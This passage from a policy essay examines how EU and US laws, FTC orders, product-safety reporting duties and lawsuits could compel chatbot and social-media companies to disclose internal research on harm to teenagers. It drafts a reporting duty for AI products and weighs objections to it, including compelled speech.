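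Even on the wider reading, parents might not see the public version until about April 2028, if OpenAI completes its first assessment in January 2027, the auditors take a year and the company then uses the full three months it has to publish.

Researchers could benefit sooner. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using the vetted route to study how Google's AI summaries affect news sites. A psychologist could ask for data on how teenagers use ChatGPT. The Act also gives unvetted researchers a right to publicly accessible data, but this is little help in studying a chatbot because almost everything of interest happens in private conversations.

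The designation may also change how the AI Act applies. Under the Act's recital 118, complying with the DSA can count as meeting the duties on systemic risk when a model is built into a designated service, as with Meta's assistant inside Instagram. OpenAI can now try to cite the recital for the model inside ChatGPT.

That might help get the survey disclosed. The DSA explicitly covers minors and mental well-being, whereas under the AI Act the company can argue that such harm is not specific to advanced models. The DSA also requires every designated service to publish a report. But OpenAI sells its models to other companies too, and the recital does not cover those uses. It may also not cover the duty to report serious incidents, since the DSA has no equivalent duty.

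*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform under DSA* reports that a Commission source told Agence Europe the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it were part of a social network, as Grok is. Meta AI on Instagram is part of a social network, so a survey about it would belong in Instagram's yearly assessment, whether or not the AI Act also applied.

### Companion chatbot laws

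California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026 to operators of *companion chatbots*. These are AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes some products, such as bots used only for customer service. A general-purpose chatbot that remembers a girl's worries from week to week probably qualifies, though its developer might argue it is a tool for work and study.

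Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. It must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of the protocol. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break.

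From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Each report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for keeping the chatbot from discussing them in a harmful way.

This is a different kind of information from what the chatbot company learned from its 16 teenagers, though the two may sound similar. Some invented examples show the difference.

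| What a company reports | Example | What a parent still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A count | "We made 1,000,000 crisis referrals last year" | Whether the chatbot helped or harmed those users |
| A protocol | "When a user mentions suicide, the chatbot gives a helpline number" | How often this works, or whether anyone calls |
| Research | "16 teenagers said their suicidal thoughts began on the chatbot" | Whether the chatbot was really the cause |

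If referrals rose from 1,000,000 to 1,500,000 the following year, the chatbot may have gained users, its users may have become more distressed, or the company may have become better at detecting distress. Having more users would not show that the chatbot had become more harmful, and better detection would be an improvement. A company could also lower its total by making the filter less sensitive, so the report would look more reassuring even though the product had become more dangerous. Even a reliable count would miss girls who feel worse about their bodies but don't mention suicide.

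Earlier drafts of SB 243 would also have required operators to count how often the chatbot itself raised suicide and to submit to outside audits, but legislators removed both requirements. The count would have covered the product's behaviour as well as the user's, which would have made it a little closer to a finding.

SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for damages of at least $1,000 per violation. The right to sue could matter more for disclosure than the annual report, since a lawsuit gives the injured person's lawyers a way to demand the company's research.

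New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Operators do not have to report anything to the state, so the law would not compel disclosure of any of the survey's findings.

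More laws followed in 2026. Washington and Oregon passed companion-chatbot laws early in the year, in addition to New York's further law on chatbots and minors and Governor Newsom's 13 bills on children and technology. Such laws mostly regulate how a chatbot behaves. That can protect a teenager more directly than publishing a survey would, because a reminder or a blocked reply reaches her when she needs it. But legislators have to know which behaviour is harmful before they can regulate it, and the companies hold much of the evidence.

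### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can order companies to provide information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act without accusing them of anything. On 11 September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies with chatbots that can act as companions: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

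Among other things, the FTC asked how the companies measure, test and monitor a chatbot's negative effects before and after release, particularly on children and teenagers. The chatbot survey is a direct answer to that question. If the company had received the order, it could not have relied on the definition of catastrophic risk or the lack of a comparison group to withhold the survey, because the FTC asked about monitoring, not proven harm. The order fits the survey better than any other existing US instrument.

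The FTC's 2025 orders are about chatbots, so they would not have covered the Instagram slides. But Facebook received an earlier section 6(b) order in December 2020, as one of nine social media and video companies the FTC was studying. The agency asked how the companies researched user engagement and how their practices affected children and teenagers. By then, the body-image slides were a year old. Whatever Facebook gave the FTC, the public learned of the slides from Haugen, nine months after the order.

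The FTC published its staff report on the nine companies in September 2024, three years and nine months after the orders. If the chatbot study takes as long, its report will come out in June 2029. The law also bars the agency from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so these reports tend to describe an industry's practices without attributing results to specific companies. Parents might read that some companies had found that some teenagers felt worse, without learning that Instagram was one of them.

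The FTC also has to choose to issue these orders. Companies have no standing duty to send it their research, so a company that starts surveying teenagers after answering an order does not have to share the results unless the FTC asks again.

### Documents from the social-media lawsuits

Far more of Meta's research has come out through the courts than through any disclosure law. Thousands of plaintiffs accuse Meta and other companies of designing products that harm young people. A federal judge in California is handling claims by families, school districts and more than 40 state attorneys general, and California's state courts are handling a parallel set of cases. In *discovery*, the stage in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other, the plaintiffs obtained internal studies and messages. Many became public in November 2025, when school districts quoted them in a filing.

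The best known is Project Mercury. According to the filing, as Reuters reported that month, Meta's researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who gave it up for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The plaintiffs say that Meta then ended the project and dismissed the results as a product of negative media coverage of the company. They quote one employee who wrote that the study did show a causal impact on social comparison, and another who feared that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. California's experts later used the same comparison to support transparency.

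Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the filing relied on selected quotations. The objection about method has some force. People know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. A week is also a short time, and the reported result is about Facebook users in general, not teenage girls on Instagram.

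But academic studies have the same problem and still get published. In a 2018 experiment with more than 2,700 participants, economists led by Hunt Allcott paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. Mercury's result is therefore believable, though the quoted passages don't give the size of the effect. Meta could have published the study with its objections, and other researchers could have tried to fix the design.

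Facebook's main objection in September 2021 was that the slides did not measure cause and effect. That was true, but if the filing is right, the company had already run an experiment, Mercury, on a closely related question and did not mention the results.

Other findings came out the same way. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude Images* (2026) describes a 2021 survey that a court filing revealed in February 2026. In a deposition, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said the company does not share survey results "in general" and called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". In 2021 he had told the *Journal* that Instagram should find a way to share overviews of its research.

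| Finding | When Meta had it | When the public learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image, "one in three" | November 2019 | September 2021 | Leak |
| Project Mercury | 2020 | November 2025 | Court filing |
| Unwanted nude images | 2021 | February 2026 | Court filing |
| Instagram recommended suspected groomers to nearly 2 million minors in three months | 2023 | November 2025 | Court filing |

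The leak took less than two years, while the courts took roughly five to reveal Meta's Mercury study. The last row comes from internal statistics that the plaintiffs cite, as Chapman and Steinberg report, and Meta may dispute the plaintiffs' interpretation.

### The trials of 2026 and the chatbot case

Duffy notes that by July 2026 two American juries had ruled against Meta in cases about young users, both in March. In New Mexico's lawsuit, jurors found that Meta had broken consumer protection law by misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children, and set penalties of $375 million. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their apps since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. Meta said it would appeal against both verdicts.

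Neither jury decided that Meta should have published its research. The New Mexico verdict comes closer, because a company can be liable for misleading people about safety when what it says differs from what it knows. But a company can still choose to say little, as Facebook mostly did before 2021. Publishing the survey would at least have given Meta a better defence against a charge of misleading people.

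In the chatbot case, lawyers for a family like the Raines could demand all of the company's research on teenagers, and the survey would be hard to withhold. The company could ask the judge to keep it confidential during the case, or it could settle. Snap and TikTok settled in January 2026, just before the first trial in the California state cases, although hundreds of other claims against them remained. Discovery also starts only after someone sues, and most of the families suing OpenAI over a suicide did so after their relative had died.

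## Whether a law could require companies to report what their research finds

Lawsuits usually reveal a company's research years after the company had it. Some older American laws can work much faster because they require a company to tell a regulator as soon as it has information suggesting that its product is dangerous, even if nobody has had an accident or sued. Congress wrote these laws for chemicals and household goods, but a law could treat a survey like Instagram's the same way.

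### Reporting duties for chemicals and consumer products

Since January 1977, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required companies that make, import, process or distribute chemicals to report substantial risks to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A company must do so immediately when it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents such a risk to health or the environment. Under EPA's guidance in the Federal Register (2003), "immediately" normally means within 30 days. EPA explains in its answers to companies' questions that the guidance, unlike the duty itself, is not binding.

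Health surveys and consumer reports can trigger the duty to report, and a company should not wait for conclusive proof. But the evidence must "reliably ascribe the effect to the chemical", and the possible harm to people must be serious, such as cancer, birth defects, death or prolonged incapacitation. A company may not weigh the risk against the chemical's economic or social benefits.

The guidance also treats a company as having information as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance has it. Those employees must report it to EPA themselves unless the company has a procedure for passing it on, in which case the company must tell them in writing whether it reported. A chemist who finds that a solvent harms workers therefore has a legal duty to report it. The researcher in the chatbot case has no such duty, and SB 53 would probably not protect her if she reported her findings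 anyway.

The best-known case under section 8(e) concerns PFOA, a chemical DuPont used to make Teflon. In June 1981 DuPont obtained data from pregnant workers showing that PFOA could pass from a mother to her fetus. EPA (2013) says it learned of the data only in March 2001, from a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents in a lawsuit over drinking water. DuPont maintained that it had already submitted similar results from animals and that the human data were not conclusive. It settled in 2005, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects (EPA 2005).

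In theory, daily penalties for the 1981 data alone could have reached $183.8 million, but EPA feared that a judge would allow much less. DuPont later paid another $3.3 million for failing to report possible health risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A reporting duty does not guarantee that companies report, and DuPont was not the only one that hadn't. In 1991 EPA offered capped penalties to companies that searched their files for unreported studies, and 123 had settled by 1996, according to a copy of an EPA filing on omb.report.

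Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) on a shorter deadline. CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports* (2018) gives them 24 hours once they have reportable information, though they can normally spend up to 10 working days investigating whether it is reportable. Under the rules, companies should consider scientific studies, customers' complaints and long-term health effects. A product can be defective even if the company made it exactly as intended.

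From 2018 to 2020, users told Fitbit that its Ionic smartwatches were overheating and burning them. By the time of the recall in March 2022, the company had received 78 reports of burns in the United States. Fitbit did not report the problem immediately, and in January 2025 it agreed to pay a civil penalty of $12.25 million, according to CPSC's *Fitbit Agrees to Pay $12.25 Million Civil Penalty* (2025).

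| | Chemicals, section 8(e) | Consumer products, section 15(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk | Information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product breaks a safety rule, has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death |
| Deadline | 30 days under EPA's guidance | 24 hours, normally after no more than 10 working days of investigation |
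| Recipient | EPA | CPSC |
| Example | DuPont, 2005 | Fitbit, 2025 |
| Penalty | $10.25 million, plus $6.25 million in projects | $12.25 million |

The CPSC still enforces its rule. In June 2026 Daikin, which makes heating and cooling equipment, agreed to pay $8.5 million for failing to report a fire hazard immediately, according to *Statement of Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman* (2026). But such penalties are small for a company like Facebook. The maximum by statute for a related series of violations is $15 million, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *CPSC Compliance*. Facebook took in more than that every three hours in 2018.

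### A draft duty for AI products

Neither law is likely to cover a chatbot or a photo-sharing app. Section 8(e) is about chemicals, and the Consumer Product Safety Act defines a consumer product as an "article", a word that fits a smartwatch much better than software. Legislators could still borrow the trigger. A duty for AI products might read:

> A company that offers an AI product to the public must inform the regulator within 30 days of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that ordinary use of the product poses a substantial risk to users' physical or mental health. A risk is substantial if the possible harm is serious or likely to affect many users. The company must give the regulator the information, but may state that it disagrees with the conclusion.

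This draft applies to products, so the amount of computation that went into a model doesn't matter. If "AI" had the broad meaning it has in SB 53, the duty would cover Instagram's ranked feed as well as a chatbot. The permission to disagree comes from CPSC's rules, which let a company report a possible danger while denying that it exists.

Facebook would have had to consider the October 2019 deck first. Suicidal thoughts are a serious matter, and 16 teenagers said theirs had started on Instagram. The company could have objected that these were only the teenagers' impressions. But if impressions can support a reasonable conclusion, the deck would have been due to the regulator in November 2019.

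The November deck is harder to classify. Feeling worse about one's body is usually less serious, so it would meet the test only if it was likely to affect many users. Even the earlier rough estimate of 13% of all teenage girls on the app would be enough, and Facebook would have had to report by the end of December 2019, about 21 months before the *Journal*'s article.

Facebook might have objected that fewer than 150 girls had answered the relevant question. But EPA's guidance suggests that doubtful evidence can become reportable when other findings support it. For example, dizziness among workers might not be reportable by itself, but it could become so if early experiments also showed that the chemical affected the nervous system. In March 2020 Instagram's researchers described how features of the app could together push teenagers towards eating disorders. Even if the November survey had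 been too weak alone, Facebook would probably have had to report the two pieces of research together by the end of April 2020.

The choice between "substantial" and "unreasonable" risk also matters, because CPSC's test for unreasonable risk takes a product's usefulness into account. Under that test, Facebook could have pointed out that 51% of lonely girls said Instagram made their loneliness better. The draft follows EPA's approach, in which benefits do not affect the duty to report. That seems right for a law about information, because a regulator can weigh the benefits after it has seen the evidence.

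### How much evidence the law should require

The draft leaves open what kind of evidence can "reasonably support" a conclusion. Legislators could accept users' own reports, require a correlation between use and harm, or insist on an experiment.

| Evidence required | Would the 2019 decks have triggered a report? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own reports | Yes, both by the end of 2019 | Users can blame the product wrongly or fail to notice its effect |
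| Correlation | Probably not, because the main results did not compare heavier and lighter users | Unhappy teenagers may use the app more, rather than the app making them unhappy |
| Experiment | No | The company decides whether to run one |

Requiring companies to report only experimental evidence would produce the most reliable reports, but it would also give them a reason to avoid experiments. A company could keep running surveys and never test whether users were right about the cause. Facebook's Project Mercury experiment would probably have met this standard for Facebook's own app, but it was not a study of teenage girls on Instagram. The company's Project Daisy experiment would not have met the standard, because hiding the count of likes made no difference to overall well-being.

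Requiring companies to report correlations would be a compromise of limited use. Suppose girls who spend three hours a day with a chatbot are twice as likely to have a body-image problem as those who spend ten minutes. The chatbot may be causing the problem, or girls who feel bad may be looking for someone to talk to. The company would have to report this figure, which fits both explanations, but not a girl's own statement that the chatbot had told her how to starve herself.

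The best solution is probably to require less evidence when the possible harm is worse. The EPA does something similar, giving different weights to the seriousness of an effect and the likelihood of exposure. An AI law could accept users' own reports of suicidal thoughts or hospital treatment, but require a larger sample or a repeated result for milder harms. Facebook would then have had to report the 16 teenagers' answers in November 2019. It would not have had to report the body-image result until March 2020, when a second presentation gave almost the same figure, and then only if that figure came from new respondents.

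### Whether companies would stop studying harm

In 2021, Facebook told senators that confidentiality promoted frank discussion of research, which is one reason to oppose such a law. Companies that must disclose unfavorable findings may stop doing the research that could produce them.

Two former Meta researchers testified on this point to a Senate subcommittee on 9 September 2025. Jason Sattizahn had worked there for six years, and Cayce Savage had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) accuses Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers. *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) says the company was uninterested in listening to its users or putting their safety first. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that four more current and former employees made similar allegations.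 The six said that after Congress began scrutinising Meta in 2021, its lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research.

The allegations are about VR headsets, but one bears directly on the Instagram slides. In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, senators cite guidance that researchers should not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. If that is accurate, Meta responded to the leak of a survey on body image partly by stopping some researchers from asking about body image.

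Meta called the claims "nonsense" and said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, Fox News reported. Its spokesperson Dani Lever said the allegations relied on a few examples "stitched together" to fit a false narrative, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Meta said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, at its VR division since the start of 2022.

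That is about four studies a month, so it is unlikely that the company had stopped doing research altogether. But the number doesn't show what the studies covered or what lawyers removed from them, so Meta could be right that there was no blanket ban and the researchers could still be right about body image.

If the researchers are right, the testimony partly supports the objection, since it shows that a company may avoid questions whose answers could embarrass it. But no law required Meta to disclose this research, and the fear of leaks, hearings and lawsuits was enough to discourage such questions. Companies may therefore avoid this kind of research even when they can keep the findings secret, though a reporting duty could make them still more reluctant to do it.

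A law could require companies to do the research as well as report it. In 2023 Senator Edward Markey asked Meta whether it had studied the social and emotional effects of chatbots on younger users. Meta did not answer the question, according to the Office of Senator Markey (2025), and he concluded that it was either hiding such research or not doing any. A duty to report would address the first possibility, but the second would require a duty to do the research.

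Under product law, CPSC treats a company as knowing whatever it would have learned by taking due care to check complaints, so Fitbit could not have escaped its duty to report by leaving reports of burns unread. A similar rule would help with injuries that users complain about, but it would help less with body image, because a girl who slowly comes to dislike how she looks is unlikely to contact customer support. Chemical law goes further and lets EPA require companies to test their products in some circumstances.

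For AI products that many teenagers use, a law could require a yearly survey with questions that the regulator writes. To estimate a share near 32.5% to within three percentage points, a company would need a random sample of about 940 girls with a body-image problem. If 40% of girls had such a problem, it would have to survey about 2,350 girls. Instagram's figure was based on the answers of fewer than 150. The larger survey would still be a small expense for a company with revenue above $500 million.

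A company could comply with the yearly survey and do no other research on harm, so the regulator would need to revise the questions as products change. Surveys of minors also require privacy safeguards and, for younger children, parental consent. Still, a modest yearly survey would be more useful than an excellent study that the company can cancel when it dislikes the early results.

### Whether weak findings would mislead people

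Another objection is that many internal findings are wrong, and publishing them could frighten parents or lead them to take away a product that helps their children. Adam Mosseri, for example, has described self-reported surveys as "notoriously problematic."

This is a real problem when a company asks many questions. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on any of 12 problems, and that a statistical test wrongly identifies harm 2.5% of the time for each. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

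1 − 0.975^12 ≈ 26%

Roughly one survey in four would then appear to show harm where none existed. A company that reported every such result would mislead readers unless it also disclosed how many questions it had asked.

A law could address this objection by requiring companies to send findings to a regulator before they are published. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) does not routinely release companies' reports until its staff have made a preliminary decision on whether there is a substantial hazard. After that, it no longer honors a company's request to keep its name, the product or the alleged defect secret, even if the staff found no such hazard.

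An AI law could work similarly. The regulator might have six months to question the company or ask for a better study, and a year from the first report to publish a summary. The summary would give the sample size, the number of questions and the company's objections. On that timetable, parents would have been able to read about Instagram's body-image result, and which girls "one in three" referred to, by December 2020.

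The deadline for publication is essential. If the report were only confidential, the regulator might decide that the evidence was too weak and do nothing, leaving Haidt and the senators no better informed. Urgent findings should be published sooner, since nobody should have to wait a year to learn that a chatbot is encouraging teenagers to kill themselves.

### Whether the duty would be compelled speech

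The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it successfully against California disclosure laws. The two most important rulings came in 2024 from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states.

In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a trade group whose members include Meta challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. The act required companies to write a report on each online service that children were likely to use. They had to assess whether the service's design could harm children, for example by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 the court held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give an opinion on a contested subject and in effect enlisted them to censor content for the state. California's promise to keep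 the reports confidential did not change the result, because companies still had to write them.

*X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided the following month, concerned a law requiring large social media companies to report to the state on their content moderation. They had to say whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these provisions, too, were probably unconstitutional, because they made companies take positions on politically controversial questions. California agreed not to enforce them in a February 2025 settlement.

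These rulings would be a serious problem for a law that required a chatbot company to write an assessment of whether its product harms children. The draft duty is different because it covers information that already exists. Instagram's researchers had already written the slides for their colleagues, and sending them to a regulator would not require Facebook to adopt an opinion. In *NetChoice*, the Ninth Circuit contrasted the reports on risks to children with a privacy rule that made companies count and disclose the requests they received from customers. The number of girls who answered "worse" is much the same kind of information as those request counts.

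Companies could reasonably object that sending the slides might seem to concede that their product is dangerous, because the draft applies only to information that supports a conclusion of substantial risk. The right to state their disagreement reduces this problem but may not remove it. Legislators could avoid most of it with a rule that requires less judgment, such as making companies hand over every survey of users under 18 about how a product affects their health. The regulator would then receive more reports, many of them reassuring, and companies would not have to judge whether any of them supported a conclusion of substantial risk.

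A duty to study, the remedy for the first objection, is more vulnerable to this one because it would make a company create something new. To reduce the risk, the regulator or a university could run the survey, and the company would only have to help contact a random sample of users. The findings would then be the regulator's or university's speech, not the company's.

Later rulings give some support to a distinction between facts and opinions, but they do not settle the matter. In March 2025 a district judge blocked the whole Design Code Act, and California appealed. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit, without giving reasons, temporarily blocked a California law on reporting the financial risks of climate change but refused to block one on reporting greenhouse gas emissions. In March 2026 a federal judge rejected xAI's request to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish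 summaries of their training data.

Chatbots add another difficulty because any harm they do comes largely from words, and a company could argue that a law about the effects of those words is a law about speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, ruling in a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but other judges may disagree. The Supreme Court said in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), however, that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings or purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A duty to report only existing survey results would have a reasonable chance of surviving on that basis, though a company would surely argue that findings about teenagers' mental health are controversial.

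### Whether lawsuits and consumer law are enough

Some legislators would rather rely on the courts. Senator Josh Hawley pushed for legal action after the 2025 hearing, Fox News reported. That month he and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for harm in federal court. Through lawsuits, lawyers can demand a company's emails as well as its slides and question executives under oath. Injured people can also receive compensation, which a report to a regulator does not provide.

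The main drawback of relying on lawsuits is delay. Project Mercury's findings took about five years to come out through the courts, and DuPont's data on pregnant workers took nearly 20. A lawsuit also needs someone who has been hurt and suspects the product, and a girl whose body image has worsened gradually may never connect this to Instagram.

Lawsuits, like a reporting duty, can discourage research, because an internal study that finds harm is useful evidence for the other side. They also don't provide the early warning that a reporting duty would. Consumer protection law mainly punishes companies for misleading people, so a regulator has little basis for a case against a company that says nothing about teenagers' mental health.

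A reporting duty would also make lawsuits more effective. If Facebook had reported in late 2019 and a regulator had published a summary a year later, families could have sued with some idea of what documents to request. Companies will object because they fear such lawsuits. Legislators could provide, as CPSC's rules do, that a report is not an admission, but they should not let a company keep evidence out of court just because the company also sent it to a regulator.

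### Frontier laws or separate statutes

Legislators could add a duty like the draft to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, or put it in a separate law. Those who favour narrow frontier laws have mostly argued about what those laws are for, not against disclosing research on users. The California committee's staff wanted SB 53 to cover only the most dire situations, and Governor Newsom's expert group recommended concentrating on new risks. Newsom has since dealt with children's safety in separate bills. In Europe, the chairs who drafted the Code of Practice's safety chapter asked the Commission to enforce that chapter only for risks specific to the most advanced models.

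This division makes practical sense. California's Office of Emergency Services has experience with disasters, not adolescent psychology, and if it received thousands of surveys, it might miss a report about a stolen model. The deadlines should differ too, because a cyberattack may require a response within hours, while checking a survey's sample and questions takes longer.

The strongest argument for a separate law is that frontier laws cover the wrong companies. A small firm could build a companion app on a model well below the computing threshold and attract millions of teenagers. Even if SB 53's definition of harm included mental health, the law would not cover that firm or Instagram's feed. A separate law could apply to any product with enough young users.

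The case for widening the frontier laws starts with the laws' own findings, where legislators wrote that companies' internal research should inform the public. SB 53 already has a reporting office, penalties and a whistleblower chapter, so legislators could add user-harm findings by amending definitions instead of building a new system. The change would also protect the researcher in the chatbot case, whose job the whistleblower chapter doesn't currently cover. New York might be able to take a small step in this direction through rulemaking, without a new law.

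Support for this view comes mainly from people who think AI safety law should cover mental health. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's negotiator on the AI Act, says the Act's risk assessment already covers it. In the United States, the closest allies are legislators who want technology companies to be more open generally. Senator Chris Coons urged Congress to pass transparency and accountability laws after hearing Sattizahn and Savage, according to his office's *Senator Coons calls for passage of transparency and accountability laws* (2025). Such laws would not need to be part of a law on frontier models.

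On balance, a separate law is the better choice, but legislators should also make two changes to the frontier laws. They should extend SB 53's whistleblower protection to employees who report serious harm to users, and require a transparency report to state whether the company has studied its model's effects on minors. The company would not have to publish the results, but parents and senators would know whether there were any to ask for.

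Judging by their public outlines, the main proposals of 2026, New York's proposed second RAISE Act and California's November recommendations, would not require companies to report surveys of users. The Kids Online Safety Act, which senators reintroduced in May 2025, comes closer in one respect, because it would require large online platforms to publish yearly audited reports on risks to minors. But it mainly covers platforms where users share content with one another, so it might not apply to chatbots. Reports that require an opinion on harm could also conflict with the *NetChoice* ruling.

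If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026, federal pre-emption would probably prevent California from adding the draft duty to SB 53. But the Act's exception for protecting minors might still let the state enact the duty as a children's safety law.
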